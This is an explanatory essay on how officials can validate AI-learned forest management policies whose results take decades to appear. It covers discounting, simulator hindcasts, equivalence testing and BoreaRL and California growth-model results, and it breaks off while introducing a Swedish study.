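# Validating AI decision policies whose results take decades to appear

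## Why outcomes that take decades are hard to learn from

Foresters, bridge engineers and coastal planners make decisions whose results appear decades later. When a forester thins a stand, cutting some trees to give the rest more light and room, the effect can take years or decades to show. Replanting may not turn a profit for a century or more, as Labarre, Domec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving forest decision-making through complex system representation*. The time between a decision and the first measurement that can show whether it was good is called the lag. Researchers have begun to train AI systems to make or recommend such decisions, and officials must decide whether to approve these systems long before their results exist. This means officials mostly can't judge a system as they would usually judge a decision-maker, by looking at how earlier decisions turned out.

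### Decisions that come in sequence

Thinning is a sequential decision problem: a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, and a single stand (a patch of forest that foresters manage as one unit) is enough to show its parts.

The state describes the forest stand at the moment of decision by its age, species and volume of wood. The action is what the forester does, such as thinning or waiting. The transition is the change from one state to the next, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance events such as storms and beetle outbreaks. The reward is the benefit from one step, such as the cubic metres of wood the stand adds before the next decision. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The horizon is the period, or the number of decisions, over which people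 judge the policy, and the policy's value is its expected total outcome over that horizon.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the description of the present state must include anything in the stand's past that still matters, such as an old drought.

None of this requires AI. Finland's guidelines for even-aged forests already amount to a policy. They specify the basal area (the summed cross-section of the trunks on a hectare) at which to thin, depending on the height of the tallest trees, and the average trunk diameter at which to fell the whole stand, as Pukkala (2026) explains in *How smart are Finland's forest management guidelines in terms of economic profitability?*

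Altamimi, Lagoa and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Wildfire Mitigation Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general definition of value. For a stand that faces five decisions, starting in state s, it comes to

V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅]

where each r is the reward from one step and E means the average over everything that chance might do. The same quantity splits into two parts, the reward from the present step plus the value of whatever state comes next:

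V(s) = E[r₁ + V(s′)]

A newly thinned stand has fewer trees to grow wood this decade, so the case for thinning depends almost entirely on V(s′), the future value of the thinned stand, which nobody has observed yet.

### Learning a policy in a simulator

For a small problem, a computer can find the best policy exactly. It works out the best final action in every possible state, then the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the present. This method is impractical for a large forest. With 3,000 stands and two possible actions in each, a single round of decisions has 2³⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 904 digits. The computer can't solve the stands one at a time because fire and beetles spread between them.

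Reinforcement learning replaces the exact calculation with trial and error. *Seeing the Forest Despite the Trees* (Crowley, Nelson and Poole, 2012) applied it to forestry planning in British Columbia, where companies hold licences over as much as several hundred thousand hectares and plan over decades or centuries. The simulator is a computer model, used as a black box, that predicts the future forest from the present forest and a set of actions. The algorithm runs a policy through the simulator from the first year to the last and adds up the rewards. It then adjusts the policy to make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely, and runs it again.

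*Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists three kinds of experience that an algorithm can learn from: simulated, historical and real. When decisions take decades to show results, real experience comes too slowly and historical records are usually thin, so the algorithm learns mostly from simulation. The resulting policy may be based on many thousands of simulated fifty-year outcomes and no real ones.

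### An invented forest agency

To illustrate the approver's position, suppose a forest agency manages 3,000 stands. Once a decade, it decides whether to thin each stand or wait. It judges its policy over fifty years, which covers five decisions per stand. In the agency's records, foresters thinned in half of past decisions and waited in the other half. The past policy is the way they made those decisions.

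A contractor now offers the agency a new policy that an AI system learned in a simulator, and the agency's director must decide whether to adopt it. The simulator predicts average growth of 5.5 cubic metres per hectare a year under this candidate policy, against 5.0 under current practice. Over fifty years, that is 275 cubic metres per hectare instead of 250.

Real claims take much the same form. Pukkala calculates that rules optimised for fluctuating timber prices would earn 17 to 36 per cent more, in net present value, than Finland's current recommendations. The figure may well be right, but it comes from models of growth, prices and wood quality, and the stands that could confirm it have not grown yet.

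### Feedback in days and feedback in decades

*Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) studies a system whose results appear much sooner, a set of 14 gates between the sea and a fjord on Denmark's west coast. As in the forest example, the controller learns in a simulator, because learning from mistakes on the real gates would mean making those mistakes with real water. But the controller relearns with each new weather forecast, and the operators can soon check its last prediction against the water level. If the simulator has the fjord wrong, they can find out within days and correct it. Frequent relearning also makes sea-level rise manageable. A strategy that works this year may fail in twenty years, so the paper proposes that the controller keep relearning as the water rises.

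The invented agency has no such option. A director who approves the candidate policy at 45 and retires at 65 will see twenty years of growth but no fifty-year outcomes. The next director will take over the policy with most of the uncertainty about it unresolved.

One difficulty is that there are few completed outcomes to learn from. Chapman and colleagues cite Atari video games, where a learning algorithm made millions of decisions and reached a level comparable to a professional player's in most of 49 games. A stand provides five decisions and one final total in half a century, and a good total does not show which of the five decisions was responsible. The agency's 3,000 stands will provide 3,000 outcomes, but all of them will have lived through the same fifty years of weather and, quite possibly, the same storms. For judging how the policy would fare in a different climate, they are closer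 to one observation than to 3,000.

Conditions change over the decades an outcome takes to appear, so old records can be badly misleading. A fifty-year outcome that is complete in 2026 began in 1976. Crowley and colleagues describe an example from British Columbia, where years of fire suppression had left many older trees, cold winters became scarce, and the mountain pine beetle then destroyed more than half of the harvestable pine in about fifteen years. A forester would have found little hint of this in growth records from before the outbreak.

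Faster feedback reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Since 1995, the United States Fish and Wildlife Service has regulated duck hunting by repeatedly counting birds, revising its population models and setting quotas. Chapman and colleagues report that even this system is developing problems because the models leave out climate change. Yearly corrections at least let an agency notice such problems early.

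Some actions are also irreversible. A forester cannot put trees back after thinning, but one who waits can still thin ten years later, though the trees will have been crowded in the meantime. In some places, the damage can extend to the soil. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated boreal forest for training policies, penalises soil warming more heavily than it rewards cooling because permafrost damage is often permanent. An agency therefore cannot treat a bad thinning policy as an experiment it can stop without lasting harm.

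Many decisions also pile up before the first result. The invented agency makes 3,000 in the first decade. If the first informative measurement takes twenty years, the agency will have made 6,000 by then, and it will have made 15,000 by the end of the horizon. A single policy makes the same mistake in every stand that meets the same description, whereas human foresters tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

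These difficulties make each other worse. The agency can get more outcomes by waiting, but by the time it has its fifty years of results, they measure how the policy performed in a climate that no longer exists.

### Where researchers have proposed learned policies, and who uses them

Forestry has the most proposals. *Reinforcement Learning in Optimizing Forest Management* (2021) models a single stand of mixed species with random growth and random natural disasters, and its learned policy chooses between clear-cutting, thinning and leaving the stand alone. Altamimi and colleagues modelled a Portuguese eucalyptus plantation at risk of wildfire, with a choice between harvesting each stand and doing nothing. Their learned policy matched the exact solution in forests small enough to compute one, and it beat a genetic algorithm, a search method that combines and selects candidate plans, in larger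 forests. But their model covers only one planning period, so its success is little evidence that the method would work for decisions that build on each other over decades.

*Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with centralized training and decentralized execution* (2024) plans repairs for a modelled network of 85 pavement sections and 11 bridges in Virginia. In *Risk-Based Multi-Threat Decision-Support Methodology for Long-Term Bridge Asset Management* (2025), written for the US Federal Highway Administration, Ghavidel, Mashrur and colleagues tested a bridge policy on a simulated Memphis network. They describe the products as research tools.

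In climate adaptation, *Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies* (Garner and Keller, 2017) searched for rules that adapt coastal defences as knowledge of sea-level rise improves. Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning in this field as well. *GNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coastal Emergency Response under Extreme Water Levels* (2026) cites studies of coastal flood risk and of flooding and transport in Copenhagen.

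As of December 2026, there appears to be no public account of an agency that routinely relies on reinforcement learning for decisions whose results take decades to appear, though an organisation could be doing so without having published it. In Finland, automated forest management recommendations are "only now approaching practical use", according to forest.fi's *Artificial intelligence reshapes private forestry*. Similar assistants already operate in Sweden, but the tools the article describes combine forest data, costs and legal rules into advice, and people make the final decision. Metsä Group's *We use an AI application in the pricing of young stand management* describes a system that the Finnish company is introducing nationwide in 2026 to set prices for work in young stands. An error in a price shows up far sooner than an error in the timing of a thinning.

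Most work on tools that make thinning decisions is still at the trial stage. *From Digital Twins to Smarter Thinning* (Byrne, 2026) describes a tool that would guide thinning during the harvest, but its developers are still validating it. *Algorithm selects trees for removal in forest trial* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that researchers in Estonia tested an algorithm that marks individual trees for cutting in a 74-year-old birch-dominated forest. The algorithm first protects trees of ecological value, such as large living and dead ones, then selects poorer and suppressed trees for removal until the stand is close to the legal minimum density. The researchers set these priorities rather than having the algorithm learn them by trial and error. *Tree-Level Decision Support Systems for Forest Management* (Perry, Schweier and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies of systems that prescribe an action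 for every tree, and still lists putting the decisions into practice among the field's open challenges.

The closest operational precedent is probably the American system for setting duck hunting quotas, which has used a formal decision model for three decades. But that model is explicit, so biologists can inspect it, and they can compare it with new bird counts as they come in. The director of the hypothetical agency therefore has no colleague elsewhere to ask how a learned thinning policy worked out.

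### Evidence that exists before the outcomes

The director can still ask for several kinds of evidence. The contractor can run a hindcast, which means running the simulator over a past period and comparing its output with what happened. Analysts can run the candidate policy in several simulators built on different assumptions and see whether the predicted gain persists. Off-policy evaluation estimates the candidate policy's value from records of decisions made under the past policy, if foresters sometimes took the actions the candidate policy would have taken in the same situations. An early measurement, such as growth in the first years after thinning, can serve as a surrogate for the distant outcome if the two are reliably linked. Field trials that earlier generations of foresters planted have already run for decades, and accelerated trials can show some effects sooner. The agency can introduce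 the policy in a few stands first and keep a randomly chosen group, the holdout, on the old policy for comparison. After approval, the agency can gather more evidence each year through monitoring and set triggers in advance, which are thresholds that oblige it to review, change or stop the policy.

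## Stating what the policy should achieve, compared with what, and by when

The invented agency's contractor predicts growth of 5.5 cubic metres per hectare a year, against 5.0 under current practice. The director couldn't hold anyone to this prediction, because it doesn't specify which stands it covers, what condition the forest should be in after fifty years, or whether a gain of 0.1 would count as success. Before anyone tests the policy, the director needs a written claim that later evidence could show to be false. It should state the outcome, the comparison policy, the horizon, the smallest difference that matters, and any harms that would be unacceptable even if the average result were good.

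Whether to thin a stand at all can depend on the outcome chosen. Parkatti, Suominen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing economic benefits and costs of carbon sinks in boreal rotation forestry*, used reinforcement learning to find the best management of Scots pine when carbon dioxide has a price. As the price rises, thinning contributes less to the total, and once the price is high enough, the best plan is to skip thinning and fell the whole stand at a later age. A thinning policy that is excellent for timber could therefore be poor for carbon. Carbon may also be the wrong measure in the far north, where dark conifers absorb sunlight. United Nations University's *From Carbon Accounting to Net Cooling* (2026) urges Canada to judge its boreal forests by net cooling, which also includes how much light they reflect and how long the carbon will stay stored.

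The claim should compare the new policy with current practice, which the agency would otherwise continue. But any new policy looks good against a weak comparison, so the claim should also name the best simple rule that someone could write down, such as thinning every stand above a certain density. The smallest difference that matters depends on what the new system costs to run and what could go wrong with it. With enough stands, an analyst could distinguish a gain of 0.02 cubic metres from zero, but a gain that small wouldn't justify changing fifty years of forestry. The agency should set the smallest gain it would act on before it sees any results, because afterwards it will tend to accept whatever gain it finds.

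### How discounting decides the answer

Economists usually count a later benefit for less than an earlier one. At a yearly interest rate r, a benefit B that arrives in year t has a present value of

B / (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an outcome in year 50 counts for 0.61 of its full value, and at 3 per cent it counts for 0.23. Reinforcement learning instead uses a discount factor, a number that multiplies a reward once for each time step before it arrives. A yearly factor of 0.95 is equivalent to a discount rate of about 5.3 per cent, so an outcome in year 50 counts for 0.08 of its full value.

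Suppose that thinning one hectare costs the invented agency €300 today and adds €1,000 worth of timber in year 50. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, that timber is worth €608 today, so the thinning is profitable. At 3 per cent it is worth €228, and with the discount factor of 0.95 only €77, so an algorithm trained with either of the last two would learn not to thin the stand.

The director should ask how long a step is. If the contractor's software applies 0.95 once per decision and the agency decides once a decade, the last decade still has a weight of 0.77, equivalent to an interest rate of about half a per cent a year. The director should also ask who chose the discount factor. Engineers sometimes lower it because learning is steadier when distant rewards count for little, a reason unrelated to how much the forest's owner cares about year 50.

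Ahtikoski, Siipilehto and colleagues (2025) found a reversal of this kind on drained peatland in northern Finland, reported in *Financial comparison between rotation forestry (RF) and continuous cover forestry (CCF)*. In rotation forestry, the owner plants a stand, eventually fells all of it and replants. In continuous cover forestry, the owner removes some of the trees at intervals and lets the forest reseed itself. Starting from bare land, rotation forestry was more profitable at 3 per cent interest and continuous cover at 5 per cent. Rotation forestry requires about €1,250 per hectare at the start for preparing the ground and planting, and the final felling comes around fifty years later. At 5 per cent, with ordinary seedlings, the discounted income no longer covers the costs. On land that already carried trees, rotation forestry was more profitable at both rates, so the claim must also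 specify the forest's starting condition.

A higher discount rate favours later felling if carbon storage is the only thing of value, according to a proof in *Complexities in the simple optimization of wood production and carbon sinks*. A growing stand stores carbon early and releases much of it after felling, so a high rate makes it better to delay felling.

Public bodies often have to use an official rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years of a British public project and 3.0 per cent for years 31 to 75, which gives year 50 a weight of 0.20. Half a percentage point of each rate reflects pure impatience, and the Treasury asks analysts to repeat the calculation without it for horizons beyond fifty years. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 3.0 and then 2.5 per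 cent, which would raise the weight of year 50 to 0.25. They would drop the second calculation and have analysts publish a schedule of undiscounted benefits for projects that span generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately. Such a schedule would also suit a thinning policy, because it shows when the gains are expected.

### Disaster risk and the interest rate

The chance of losing a stand reduces the weight of future results much as interest does. If storms and fires destroy a stand with a probability of 2 per cent a year, it has a 36 per cent chance of surviving for fifty years. Multiplying that by the 0.61 for 1 per cent interest gives 0.22, almost the same weight as 3 per cent interest with no disasters. *Impact of Risk of Storm on Faustmann Rotation* (Loisel, 2013) examines whether adding the risk to the interest rate and leaving disasters out of the model reproduces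 the best thinnings under storm risk, and finds that the risk itself moves them earlier.

*Reinforcement Learning in Optimizing Forest Management* included the disasters in the simulation and let the algorithm choose between rotation forestry and continuous cover. Disaster risk did act like a higher interest rate, but it also tended to shift the best choice from rotation forestry to continuous cover, which earlier studies had not found. This is probably because, as on the Finnish peatland, a high rate and a high risk both do the most harm to the system whose costs come early and income comes late. A doctoral thesis that includes the study, *AI for Optimal and Sustainable Forest Management* (2022), concludes that continuous cover with several species is often more profitable than clear-cutting a single species, especially when the calculation includes disasters.

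An analyst who only compares thinning dates within rotation forestry would miss this option, whatever discount rate they used. Simulating storms and also raising the discount rate to allow for them counts the same storms twice, so the claim should state whether the analyst simulated storms or raised the rate.

### What happens after the last year

The agency's formula for value adds up the rewards from five decisions and leaves out anything that happens afterwards. If the reward is timber income, the best final action is to fell everything saleable, because a tree still standing at the end earns nothing. Earlier decisions are affected too, since there is no gain from planting in year 40. The agency's own reward is growth, which creates a different problem. Because the benefits of thinning come only later, a policy that maximises fifty-year growth will avoid thinning in the last decade, even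 where the stand needs it. Either policy can score well while leaving the next generation a worse forest.

The remedy is to give the final state a value of its own:

V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅ + F(s_end)]

Here F(s_end) is what the forest is worth when the simulation stops, with any discounting already included in each term. Foresters have had a way to calculate such a value since the nineteenth century. As Parkatti (2021), in *On the economics of continuous cover and rotation forestry*, recounts, Martin Faustmann valued forest land in 1849 by discounting its net income over an infinite future. If one rotation of T years has a present value of N and the owner repeats it forever, the total is

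N + N·bᵀ + N·b²ᵀ + … = N / (1 − bᵀ), where b = 1 / (1 + r)

The lower the discount rate, the more a policy's estimated value depends on what happens after the simulation ends. For a 65-year rotation, all the later rotations together add 17 per cent to the value of the first at 3 per cent interest, and 110 per cent at 1 per cent. If a forest yields the same benefit every year forever, 61 per cent of its value at 1 per cent interest arises after year 50. A director who picks a low rate out of concern for later generations, but stops the simulation at year 50 without counting the forest's remaining value, ignores most of what those generations would receive.

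Researchers have made this mistake too. Parkatti mentions a 2020 model that omits everything after the current rotation. Some older studies fixed the final structure of the forest in advance and optimised only how to reach it, which can rule out better plans. The agency could instead run the simulator to year 100 and check what the first fifty years of decisions lead to. F is itself a model's prediction, so the contractor should also show whether the candidate policy still performs better if F is half or double the estimate.

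### BoreaRL and the slow objective

BoreaRL, which Dsouza and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, shows how much these choices matter. Its two objectives for a boreal forest are to store carbon and to protect permafrost, the ground that stays frozen all year.

Each run simulates fifty years. The simulator draws a site between 56 and 65 degrees north, generates random weather, and calculates the flows of heat, water and carbon in half-hour steps. It tracks the temperature of the canopy, trunks, snow, surface soil and deep soil. Drought and a high share of conifers make fire more likely, while mild winters and dense stands favour insect outbreaks.

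Once a year the policy picks one of 25 actions. Each combines one of five density changes (removing 100 or 50 trees per hectare, doing nothing, or planting 50 or 100) with one of five target shares of conifers, from none to all in steps of a quarter. The policy then receives two rewards, each capped between −1 and 1:

carbon reward = (carbon gained) / 2 − penalties

thaw reward = (cooling − 2.5 × warming) / 40

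The first formula measures the year's carbon gain in kilograms per square metre, with penalties for things like overcrowding and pointless actions. Cooling is the heat that flows out of the deep ground over the year, and warming is the heat that flows into it, both in megajoules per square metre. In a year with 20 units of cooling and 10 of warming, the thaw reward is (20 − 25) / 40, or −0.125, even though the ground lost more heat than it gained. The user chooses the weight of each reward in the combined score.

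Dsouza and colleagues tested three learned policies and four fixed rules. Two of the learned policies use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. One of the two also selected which sites to train on. The standard version is "gated", meaning it handles planting separately from other actions and excludes impossible actions.

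| Policy | Combined score over fifty years |
|---|---|
| PPO that selected its training sites | 8.5 ± 3.0 |
| Standard gated PPO | 4.7 ± 6.0 |
| Fixed rule: aim for 1,000 trees per hectare | 4.3 ± 3.4 |
| Fixed rule: restore 100 per cent conifers | 4.1 ± 2.9 |
| EUPG, a different learning algorithm | 1.7 ± 5.0 |
| Fixed rule: leave the density unchanged | −2.5 ± 2.4 |
| Fixed rule: add 100 trees per hectare every year | −3.2 ± 6.1 |

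The best possible score is about 50. Standard PPO scores 7.2 points higher than leaving the density unchanged, but only 0.4 higher than aiming for 1,000 trees per hectare, a gap that could easily be chance. The ± figures give the spread across 100 simulated test runs of a single trained policy, so they don't show how results would differ if the policy were trained again. Standard PPO also has a much wider spread than the 1,000-tree rule for nearly the same average, which probably means more very bad runs.

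The version that selected its training sites led by more than luck in the test runs could explain. A small neural network scored each site, and the algorithm trained only on sites above a threshold, which it raised or lowered according to its progress. The sites it kept were mostly north of 60 degrees and had little potential for warming the ground, while those it skipped were further south and had about sixteen times as much. But the scoring network was random and never learned anything, and only one policy was trained, so it's unclear whether another random network would have sorted the sites as usefully. An agency with southern forests should ask for results from southern sites alone.

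Permafrost was harder to learn than carbon because its signal is slow and noisy. Planting trees raises the carbon total fairly soon and fairly reliably. Conifers cool the ground in winter by catching snow, which lets cold into the soil, but they warm it in summer because their dark crowns absorb heat. The steady carbon signal masked the permafrost signal. Standard PPO scored 8.8 for carbon and −0.2 for thaw when all the weight was on permafrost, but only 7.1 for carbon when all the weight was on carbon. It had barely learned to respond to the weights, which a single combined score would have hidden. A director should therefore ask for each objective's result separately, particularly the slowest one's.

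### Harm that no average may offset

To see what the factor of 2.5 changed, Dsouza and colleagues also trained standard PPO with two other thaw rewards.

| Thaw reward | Treatment of warming | Combined score | Warming of the deep ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Counts 2.5 times as much as cooling | 4.7 ± 6.0 | about 0.1 MJ |
| Contrast | Depends on the ratio of warming to cooling | 4.9 ± 3.2 | about 2.0 MJ |
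| Raw degree days | Counts the same as cooling | 5.2 ± 3.7 | about 5.0 MJ |

The policy with the highest score let through about fifty times as much heat as the one with the lowest. The amounts of heat can be compared, but the scores can't really be, since each policy was presumably scored with its own reward. A claim should therefore state serious harms in physical units.

Even with the factor of 2.5, a policy can still offset warming with enough cooling in other years or with enough carbon. Because of the cap, warming beyond 16 megajoules in a year with no cooling adds no further penalty. The simulator also holds the top of the permafrost at a fixed temperature, so the simulated ground can never thaw beyond recovery.

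When harm is irreversible, a limit on it is safer than a penalty factor. The agency could reject any policy that exceeds a stated amount of damage in more than, say, 1 in 100 simulated runs, however well it does otherwise. The limit has to allow some probability of damage because no policy can prevent every storm. A strict limit may exclude a very good policy that barely exceeds it, and there is no obviously correct place to set it. But the director can see and debate a limit, whereas a penalty factor is easy to overlook inside a training program.

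Dsouza and colleagues intend BoreaRL as a tool for experiments and hypotheses, "not as a deployment-ready decision support system". To be used in practice, it would need to be calibrated against field data, reviewed by experts and integrated with existing planning tools.

### The written claim for the invented agency

After some negotiation, the director and the contractor of the invented agency might sign this:

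> From 2027 to 2076, stands under the candidate policy will grow by an average of at least 0.2 cubic metres per hectare a year more than comparable stands under current practice, and more than stands under a rule that thins at a fixed density. Growth includes both standing and harvested wood. The claim covers all 3,000 stands, starting from their present condition. The contractor forecasts growth under the candidate policy of 4.5 cubic metres per hectare a year in the first decade, then 5.4, 5.8, 5.9 and 5.9 in the next four, compared with 5.0 throughout under current practice. At the end of 2076, stands under the candidate policy will hold at least as much saleable standing wood as those under current practice. The policy will never thin on ground where machinery would do lasting damage to the soil. In every decade, the share of its stands destroyed by storms and beetles will be at most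 one percentage point higher than under current practice. A breach of either of these last two limits counts as failure, whatever the average growth.

The forecast still averages 5.5, but the required gain is 0.2 because that is the smallest gain that would justify the change. The figures are undiscounted, so readers can apply their own discount rate. At 3 per cent, with each decade's growth counted at the end of the decade, the extra 25 cubic metres per hectare are discounted to 6.6.

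The decade figures also show that the candidate policy should fall behind at first. Its stands will have grown 5 cubic metres per hectare less than the others after ten years, and 1 less after twenty. The director who signs will probably have retired before the policy is expected to pull ahead. But if growth in the first decade is 3.5 instead of 4.5, the agency will know by the end of 2036 that the forecast was wrong.

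## Testing the simulator against recorded history

The contractor's forecast of 5.5 cubic metres per hectare a year comes entirely from a simulator. If the simulator is wrong about how trees respond to thinning, the forecast is wrong too, however well the AI system has learned. The director can't compare the simulator with the forest of 2076, but an analyst can run a hindcast, for example by starting the simulator from the state of the agency's stands in 1995 and comparing its results with the measurements of 2025.

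### Choosing the records, the quantity and the error limit

Growth simulators contain parameters, such as how much a spruce of a given size grows each year in a given amount of shade. Developers calibrate a simulator by adjusting these parameters until its output fits a set of measurements. The simulator will usually reproduce those measurements, so agreement with them is weak evidence that it is accurate. The agency should hold back some of its records from calibration and have someone other than the contractor test the simulator on them.

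*Evaluating forest growth models* (Vanclay and Skovsgaard, 1997) warns that testing a simulator on randomly held-back records can miss a serious error. Fertile soil can support more trees and also makes them grow faster, so the crowded stands in ordinary inventory records may be the fast-growing ones. A simulator calibrated on those records could predict that crowding speeds up growth, and it would pass the test because the held-back records show the same pattern. Thinning and spacing trials would expose the mistake because the researchers themselves set the stand density.

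A policy trained in such a simulator would gain little by thinning. Vanclay and Skovsgaard therefore prefer test data that differ from the calibration data in place, period, management or the organisation that collected them. Holding data back leaves fewer records for calibration, which makes the parameters less accurate. To correct for this, they suggest recalibrating on all the records after the test.

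The agency's choice depends on how much thinning changes growth, so the analyst should test the simulator on the growth of thinned stands minus the growth of similar unthinned ones. A simulator could accurately predict the average growth of the whole forest but get this difference wrong, which would make it useless for the agency's choice.

The acceptable error follows from the written claim. The contractor forecasts a gain of 0.5 cubic metres per hectare a year, and the agency requires at least 0.2, so the policy isn't worth adopting if the simulator overstates the gain by more than 0.3. That limit is only 6 per cent of current growth. The agency should write the limit down before the test, for the same reason it fixed the required gain in advance.

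The analyst should break the errors down by age, species, soil and density. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, and the candidate policy may move the forest towards the conditions where the simulator is least accurate.

### Presuming the simulator wrong

An equivalence test suits simulators better than a conventional statistical test. It starts from the assumption that the simulator's error exceeds the limit, and the simulator passes only if there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. In a conventional test, the starting assumption is that predictions and observations agree, and it is rejected only on strong evidence. Very little data will hardly ever provide such evidence, so even an inaccurate simulator will usually pass.

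Suppose the invented agency has 20 pairs of plots, with one plot in each pair thinned and the other left alone. On average, the simulator overstates the growth of the thinned plots, relative to the unthinned ones, by 0.2 cubic metres per hectare a year. The agency then gets records from another 480 pairs, and the average error stays the same.

| | 20 pairs | 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
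| 90 per cent confidence interval | −0.23 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Conventional test | No significant error, so the simulator passes | Significant error, so it fails |
| Equivalence test with a limit of 0.3 | Fails | Passes |

With 20 pairs, the conventional test finds no significant error, even though the true error could be as large as 0.6, enough to turn the predicted gain into a loss. With 500 pairs, the error is almost certainly real but too small to affect the decision. The equivalence test gives the useful result in both cases because it passes the simulator only when the data show that the error is too small to affect the decision.

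The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one for overestimates and one for underestimates. The simulator passes only if the data rule out an error of 0.3 or more in both directions. At the standard 5 per cent level, this is equivalent to checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

An agency with few records will often be unable to validate any simulator against them. That can be frustrating when the simulator is good, but the director would at least know that nobody has shown it to be good.

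### The Forest Vegetation Simulator in California

The United States Forest Service has developed the Forest Vegetation Simulator for more than three decades. It predicts how much each tree in a sampled stand will grow and how likely it is to die. Every registry that issues carbon credits for improved forest management accepts it. Yet Herbert, Fried and Butsic (2023), in *Validation of Forest Vegetation Simulator Model Finds Overprediction of Carbon Growth*, could find no earlier study that compared its predictions with measured tree growth in California.

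Field crews had measured plots across the state between 2001 and 2009 and returned about ten years later. Herbert and colleagues entered the first measurements into the simulator and ran it to the date of the second visit. They made no local adjustments because they wanted to test the simulator as people typically use it. They then converted the predicted and measured tree sizes into carbon with the same equations, so that any difference came from the predicted growth. The final data covered 69,480 trees in 3,024 stands.

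The equivalence tests used limits of 5, 10 and 25 per cent. At each limit, one test checked whether the average prediction was close enough to the average observation. Another checked the slope of a line fitted through the stands, which shows whether the simulator's predictions distinguish fast-growing stands from slow ones. A slope of 1 means that when the simulator predicts one more tonne in one stand than in another, the measured difference is also one tonne on average.

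| Test | Carbon stock after ten years | Yearly carbon growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average within 5 per cent | Pass | Fail |
| Average within 10 per cent | Pass | Fail |
| Average within 25 per cent | Pass | Pass |
| Slope within 5 per cent of 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Slope within 25 per cent of 1 | Pass | Fail |

The simulator overpredicted growth by 27 per cent on average, predicting 0.26 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year where the crews had measured 0.21. (These rounded figures give 24 per cent.) The slope for growth was about 0.74, so the simulator also exaggerated the differences between stands. Random errors in the predictions would flatten the slope somewhat even without a systematic fault, but either problem would mislead someone using the simulator to choose between stands.

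The stock prediction passed so easily because most of the carbon was already there at the first visit. The average stand held 12.26 tonnes of carbon per hectare at the second visit, and only about 2.1 of those tonnes had grown since the first. A simulator that predicted no growth would have put the average stock just 17 per cent too low, which is within the 25 per cent limit. For the same reason, an error of roughly a quarter in growth became an error of 4 per cent in the stock.

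That protection weakens with time. If both growth rates continued unchanged for fifty years, the predicted stock would be 12 per cent too high, and the error would keep rising after that. California's carbon market requires landowners to account for the effects of management over a hundred years. A contractor's claim that a simulator "predicts forest volume to within 5 per cent" may be true but show very little about how well it predicts growth.

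To find out where the simulator failed, Herbert and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic of a stand while holding the others constant. Growth predictions were 44 per cent too high in the Klamath Mountains and 22 per cent too high in the western Sierra Nevada, but 10 per cent too low in two other regions. They were 60 per cent too high on the poorest land. The error was under 4 per cent in stands less than 50 years old and largest in stands between 50 and 150 years old.

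The regression also produced an overall gap of 60 per cent between predicted and observed growth, 0.259 against 0.162 tonnes (the paper prints 55 per cent). The regression's averages are estimates for a statistically adjusted mix of stands, while the 27 per cent describes the stands as the crews found them, so the 60 per cent does not correct the earlier figure. The gaps for most individual groups are far smaller than 60 per cent, so the regression is more useful for locating the errors than for measuring their overall size.

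Herbert and colleagues tested the simulator only on stands where crews found no signs of cutting or fire, which is an important limitation for judging a thinning policy. They excluded the other stands because the records didn't show precisely enough what had happened. To simulate a thinning, an analyst needs to know when it took place and which trees the foresters removed. The results still matter for managed forests, as Herbert and colleagues argue, because any forecast for a thinned stand also depends on the basic growth equations. But a simulator could have perfect growth equations for undisturbed stands and still exaggerate how strongly trees respond to extra light.

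The study also compared only trees that were alive at both visits, so it didn't test predictions of tree deaths. Thinning is partly a way of harvesting trees before crowding kills them, so an error in predicted deaths would affect the estimated benefit of thinning.

The simulator may still be suitable for some uses. It can calibrate itself to a site if the user supplies earlier measurements of the same trees, or cores that show their past growth. Herbert and colleagues think reliable growth forecasts will almost certainly require this calibration. The director should therefore ask whether the simulator that passed the contractor's tests had the same version and calibration as the one used to train the policy.

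### How a bias can reverse the decision

Suppose that the simulator behind the invented agency's forecasts also predicts 27 per cent too much growth. If the error is the same for both policies, dividing each forecast by 1.27 gives the true growth:

candidate policy: 5.5 / 1.27 = 4.33

current practice: 5.0 / 1.27 = 3.94

The candidate policy still leads, and its gain of 0.39 exceeds the required 0.2, so the decision was right even though the forecasts were badly wrong.

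Now suppose that the simulator overpredicts growth by 27 per cent under the candidate policy and by only 4 per cent under current practice:

candidate policy: 5.5 / 1.27 = 4.33

current practice: 5.0 / 1.04 = 4.81

The candidate policy now loses by 0.48, so the decision is wrong even though the average error is smaller than before. The candidate's forecast is 10 per cent higher than the forecast for current practice, so its lead disappears once the simulator inflates it by 10 per cent more than the other. If the forecast for current practice is exact, inflating the candidate's forecast by 6 per cent is enough to push the gain below 0.2.

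The simulator's errors are quite likely to differ between two policies, because the policies produce different forests. In California, its predictions were nearly right for young stands but much too optimistic for older ones. A comparison of regular felling with letting the trees stand longer would therefore have made the longer wait look better than it was. Herbert and colleagues raise this concern about carbon projects, many of which earn their credits by delaying felling.

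A Swedish study shows a bias in the growth predictions of Heureka, the main planning system for Swedish forests, that depends on the type of management. Heureka's predictions had agreed well with measurements in earlier tests on even-aged stands. In *Evaluating the performance of mainstream Swedish growth models in uneven-aged forestry systems*, Grzeszkiewicz, Appiah Mensah and colleagues (2025) used 73 plots at 27 sites to test it on selection cutting, a form of continuous cover forestry that keeps trees of many sizes in the same stand.

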